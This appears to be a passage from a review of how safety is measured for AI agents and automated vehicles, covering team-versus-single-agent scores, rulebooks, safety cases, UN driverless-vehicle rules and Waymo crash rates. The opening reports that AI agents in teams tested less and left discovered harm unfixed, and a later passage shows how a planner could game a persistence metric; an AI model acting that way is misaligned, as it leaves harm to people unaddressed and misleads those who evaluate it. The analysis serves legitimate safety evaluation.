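Even a perfect score for each agent could miss risks that arise when agents work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on software and consulting tasks. A single agent's safety score was about 24 percentage points higher than a team's.

Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each team member leaves a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams checked their work less and were less likely to fix harm when they found it. The researchers estimated how much of the gap remained after accounting for these differences one by one.

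| Differences accounted for | Remaining advantage of a single agent |
|---|---|
| None | 24.1 points |
| Whether any agent tested the work | 18.4 points |
| Also whether any agent discovered harm | 16.8 points |
| Also whether any agent tried to fix it | 3.9 points |

The three behaviours together account for 84% of the gap. The largest drop comes at the last step, which suggests that teams often failed both to look for harm and to act on it. The agents themselves determined whether to test and fix problems, so the calculation alone doesn't prove that testing and fixing caused the difference. The researchers found further support when they put one agent in charge of safety, and the team then tested and fixed problems much as a single agent did. A written safety document raised the score modestly but didn't restore testing and fixing.

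The scoring schemes cover little of this. OWASP adds at most one point out of ten to its sum of ratings when an agent works with others, but a team with a safety lead could get the same rating as a team without one. Narayanan and Nagaraj's scheme blocks every agent that depends on one that has failed its tests. In their simulation, one agent's failure blocked six other agents. But if every agent passes alone, the scheme blocks none of them, even if nobody on the team then does the safety checks. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) has a similar gap, because it checks cars only in pairs.

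## Reporting several measures, and the case for keeping one number

Reporting several measures would reveal some of the dangers that a single score misses. But people have good reasons for wanting one number, and even with several measures, someone still has to make a decision.

### Why people want one number

An emergency braking system must decide within a fraction of a second whether to brake. At a closing speed of 15 m/s, every tenth of a second of delay uses up 1.5 m of the gap. A computer can calculate a dozen measures in that time, but a person can't weigh them against each other, so someone has to set a rule in advance that combines them into a single yes or no. For example, the car might brake if time-to-collision (TTC) is below 1 second and required deceleration is above 6 m/s².

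A regulator that licenses vehicles also has to approve or reject them. If it publishes a pass mark, every manufacturer knows in advance what to achieve, and a court can check whether the regulator applied the mark equally. Buyers and researchers want to know which of two systems is better, and they can seldom work that out from a table of 20 measures. Teoh and colleagues see value in simple benchmarks, such as police-reported crashes per mile, because these are quick to produce and easy to use. They add that a vehicle isn't necessarily safe just because it has a lower crash rate than human drivers.

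A long list also makes selective reporting easier. Suppose two planners are equally safe and a developer compares them on 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of showing a significant difference by luck. The chance of at least one such difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the chance of at least one in the developer's favour is 40%. The developer can then advertise only that one. With a single measure chosen beforehand, the chance of a favourable difference by luck is 2.5%. Real measures overlap, so the risk from a list is lower than 40% but well above 2.5%.

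Statisticians can correct for the differences that appear by luck when many measures are compared. Under Holm's method, which Zhu and colleagues used for their planner comparisons, the clearest of 20 differences counts as statistically significant only if luck alone would produce it less than 0.25% of the time. The correction doesn't help if the developer leaves unfavourable measures out of the report, and readers can detect that only if the developer published the full list of measures before the tests.

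All of these arguments are about the moment of decision, so they are compatible with keeping the measures separate until then. The alternatives below differ mainly in how long the measures stay separate and who finally weighs them.

### A risk state with four parts

Salah and colleagues propose describing traffic by a "risk state" with four separate parts:

r = [exposure, imminence, potential severity, persistence]

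Exposure is the number of road users or possible conflicts. Imminence is how close an encounter is to a collision, measured with values available during the encounter, such as time to collision (TTC). Potential severity depends on speeds and on whether a pedestrian or cyclist is involved. Persistence is whether the danger is momentary, lasting or growing. Observed post-encroachment time (PET) is known too late to help measure imminence, but a series of low values counts towards exposure and persistence. A crash probability from extreme value theory could measure imminence and part of potential severity.

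Reporting the parts separately helps because they call for different responses. Suppose a roadside computer rates each of four parts from 0 to 1. At a quiet junction, a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and the ratings are 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. At a busy junction, slow cars and pedestrians have been passing too close to each other all morning, but nobody is about to collide, and the ratings are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Both sets average 0.5, but the first junction needs an immediate warning, while the second needs different signal timing, which can wait for the next cycle.

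Salah and colleagues call the risk state a conceptual interface and leave its definitions and weights to each user. The control systems they review do not test it. Its four parts come from the same tracks, so one tracking error can distort all of them, and agreement between them is weak evidence that they are correct.

A planner trained on the component measures could exploit their definitions. Suppose persistence is the longest unbroken period with a TTC below 3 seconds. If a car eases off once a second, just enough to raise its TTC to 3.1 seconds, its persistence never exceeds one second, however long it repeats this.

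### Ordered rules

A developer can also rank the rules, in what engineers call a rulebook. The planner compares candidate plans on the most important rule and moves to the next rule only if plans tie, so a gain on a lower rule can never make up for a violation of a higher one.

Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a road with a solid centre line. The rules, in order of priority, are to leave the cyclist 1.5 m of room, stay on the correct side of the line and avoid delay. A weighted sum instead gives 10 penalty points for each metre short of 1.5 m, 2 for each second over the line and 0.5 for each second of delay.

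| Plan | Missing room | Time over the line | Delay | Weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0.6 m | 0 s | 0 s | 6 |
| Pass wide, over the line | 0 m | 4 s | 1 s | 8.5 |
| Stay behind the cyclist | 0 m | 0 s | 20 s | 10 |

The weighted sum picks the first plan, squeezing past, because it has the lowest penalty. The rulebook rejects that plan on the first rule and the wide pass on the second, so the car stays behind. Doubling the weight on missing room would raise the first plan's penalty to 12, and the weighted sum would then pick the wide pass. But if staying behind meant a delay of a minute, that weight would have to exceed 50 before staying behind scored better than squeezing past, whereas the rulebook rejects squeezing past however long the delay.

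The same property can produce absurd results. With this order, the car would follow the cyclist for half an hour on an empty road rather than cross the centre line for four seconds. If the developer ranks delay above line crossing, the car makes the wide pass, but it will also cross the line to save a tenth of a second. Choosing the order is therefore a judgment call, just as choosing weights is.

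Continuous quantities are also a problem for rulebooks, because exact ties are rare. If the first rule is to minimise the probability of a crash, a plan with a probability of 0.000100 beats one with 0.000101, and the lower rules almost never matter. Treating small differences as ties would give the lower rules more influence, but then there may be no best plan.

Suppose a rulebook ranks the room left for a cyclist above delay, and treats differences in room below 0.1 m as ties. Plan A leaves the full 1.5 m and adds 20 seconds, plan B leaves 0.08 m less than that and adds 10 seconds, and plan C leaves 0.16 m less and adds no time. B beats A on delay and C beats B on delay, but A beats C on room, so the ranking is circular. Rounding the missing room down to a multiple of 0.1 m fixes this, but a planner that minimises delay will then learn to take 0.09 m of the cyclist's room every time, because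 the rulebook doesn't penalise it.

### Safety cases and their indicators

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a general claim, which is divided into smaller ones until each can be supported by a test, an analysis or a record. Waymo's general claim is that its driverless service poses no unreasonable risk. To support it, the company divides up the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria and assesses the evidence before deployment. In some collision-avoidance tests, it compares its software with a driver who is sober and already watching the danger, a stricter standard than the average human driver.

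UL 4600, a safety standard for automated products first published in 2020, adds safety performance indicators. Each is a measurement with a threshold, tied to one claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the developer can no longer rely on the claim, even if no crash has happened. Uber, for example, could have used an indicator that counted how often its software reclassified tracked objects. A high count would have cast doubt on any claim that the software could predict pedestrians' paths, even if there had been no near misses.

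An indicator can also measure behaviour unrelated to distance, such as the share of stopped school buses that a car passes. If the claim is that this share is below 1 in 1,000, showing it with 95% confidence takes 3,000 encounters without a violation, by the rule of three. A developer can make the claim easier to support by choosing a looser threshold or by counting buses that had already switched off their lights.

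Indicators test only the claims that somebody wrote down. An indicator for the claim "the software stops for school buses" would have counted Waymo's January 2026 violation in Austin as a success, because the car stopped, and drove on only after a remote assistant made a mistake. To catch the violation, the claim had to cover the whole service, including the people who assist the cars.

The more serious weakness of a safety case is that its author usually wants the system approved, and so tends to look for evidence that supports approval. The result can be long and consistent yet omit a serious hazard. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though it had a safety case. The official review found in 2009 that the people responsible for the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown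 for 30 years, and had treated writing it as paperwork.

A safety case is more trustworthy if a reviewer is assigned to refute it and can see the failed tests as well as the successful ones. Data from the road also offer some protection. Waymo, for example, uses its crash record to check after release whether its safety case was right. This check works well for common crashes, but it comes too late to protect the people involved in them.

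### Measures kept out of training

A developer can keep the single score for training and ranking, and report beside it other measures that no planner has been trained to improve. Zhu and colleagues recommend this check. One of their examples is Plan-R1, a planner for the closed-loop simulator nuPlan. After reinforcement learning, its overall score rose by 0.034 in traffic that replayed recordings and by 0.067 in traffic that reacted to the car.

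A continuous measure showed that one aspect of the ride had become rougher. On average, the highest jerk along the direction of travel in each scene rose by 0.14 m/s³ in replayed traffic and 0.21 m/s³ in reacting traffic. The pass-or-fail comfort term showed no clear change in replayed traffic and fell by only 0.009 in reacting traffic. The extra measures also showed an improvement, as the planned paths became smoother.

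These measures stay informative only while nobody optimises them, including by using them to choose which version to release. If a developer trains 20 equally good versions and releases the one with the lowest measured jerk, that version will on average look 1.9 standard deviations better than it is, purely through luck in the test. Testing the chosen version on new scenes removes this error, but not if the developer keeps using the new results to choose again, because the separate measure then becomes a second target. Keeping the measure secret would make this harder, but outsiders could not check it.

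### How regulators combine the evidence

The UN adopted its first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules are two regulations with largely the same aim.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes the proposed Global Technical Regulation, which would require a manufacturer to have a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, write a safety case, and monitor the vehicles after release. UN News (2026) adds that simulators must meet strict credibility criteria, the condition Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set for relying on virtual miles. The vehicles must also store data about their automated driving, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises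 China's role* (2026).

The regulators chose not to set a single pass mark. A March 2026 meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs describes the drafts as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass-or-fail criteria. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the January draft, also contrasts the safety case with a single performance metric.

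This makes it harder to game the rules by tuning a vehicle to one test, but it leaves more to the judgment of the people who apply them. "No unreasonable risk" has no number attached, so two authorities could read the same safety case and disagree. An auditor may also approve a company because its written procedures look good, even if its engineers ignore them. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement by the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules as a beginning but not as definitive validation of the technology.

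Xinhua reports that the United States, China, the EU, Japan, Canada and the UK endorsed the technical regulation. Each country must write it into law before it binds manufacturers there. US federal regulators currently depend heavily on crash reports. Since June 2025, they have required reports only for crashes above damage thresholds closer to those for human drivers, which removes many trivial contacts from the data. Teoh and colleagues point out that no national rule requires companies to report their mileage, which is needed to calculate crash rates from the reports.

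### Crash rates of deployed fleets

Waymo does publish its mileage. Its latest results, released in September 2026, cover its 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The comparison group is all passenger-vehicle drivers on non-freeway roads in the same areas, weighted toward the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The crash counts below are calculated from the published reductions. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's counts (by the exact Poisson method) but treat the human rates as known.

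| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

Chance cannot explain reductions of this size, so the main uncertainty is the human benchmark. Waymo raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the injury reduction would be 74%. The choice of city matters more. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% below the local benchmark but only 66% below the Phoenix one. A company could therefore make its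 cars look safer by comparing them with human drivers in a more dangerous city, so the benchmark has to match where the cars drive.

Teoh and colleagues independently found a 68% reduction, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. They compared about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human-driven miles. For non-fatal injury crashes, the reduction was 81%, with an interval from 68% to 89%.

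Part of the difference in injuries comes from empty cars. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in that comparison, 31 involved a car with nobody inside, and only 6 of those caused or may have caused an injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with passengers on board. But empty cars can't explain most of the benefit, because their airbags still deploy in a crash and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

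Rarer types of crash take more miles to measure precisely. The same study found three Waymo crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human one. The interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate could have been less than half the human rate or more than three times it. Waymo's newer data contain 9 injury crashes with cyclists where human drivers would have had 65.

When companies don't publish their mileage, researchers can compare only the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does. The mix can look worse even when the rate of every type falls. Rear-end crashes make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes but only 17% of those expected from human drivers, although Waymo has about half as many rear-end crashes per mile. Their share is larger because other types fell even more.

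### What the crash data can check

These figures show that near misses of one type can't substitute for crashes of another. Human drivers in these cities would have 2.4 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections for every rear-end injury crash. Waymo had 88 rear-end injury crashes, so an analyst who assumed the human proportions would predict about 210 at intersections, but Waymo had 15.

The choice of which vehicle's time-to-collision (TTC) to measure also matters. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, Waymo cars were in 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes, and another vehicle hit the Waymo car in 13 of them. TTC between the Waymo car and the vehicle ahead would cover only the other two. To predict those 13, an analyst would have to measure the gap behind the Waymo car and how abruptly it brakes.

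Outsiders can't yet use Waymo's data to test whether near misses and crashes rise together. The downloads contain crashes and miles but no near misses, and five cities are too few for a convincing test. The cities' injury rates range from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, but if all five had the same true rate, chance would produce differences at least this large about 18% of the time. Comparing software versions is even harder. Each version has too few crashes to assess alone, so Waymo pools them all, and the pooled record can't show whether the latest update made the cars safer.

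Even 271.3 million miles are too few for a reliable fatality rate, and Waymo doesn't publish one. The human drivers that Teoh and colleagues studied were in 4,895 fatal crashes, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would be in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower than the human one, the fleet could have at most one fatal crash. A fleet whose true rate was 80% below the human one would still fail that test about a third of the time.

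Waymo has tried to fill the gap with simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is evidence that the software avoids some of the mistakes that kill people now. But the reconstructions include only human drivers' crashes, so they can't show how often the software would cause kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers don't.
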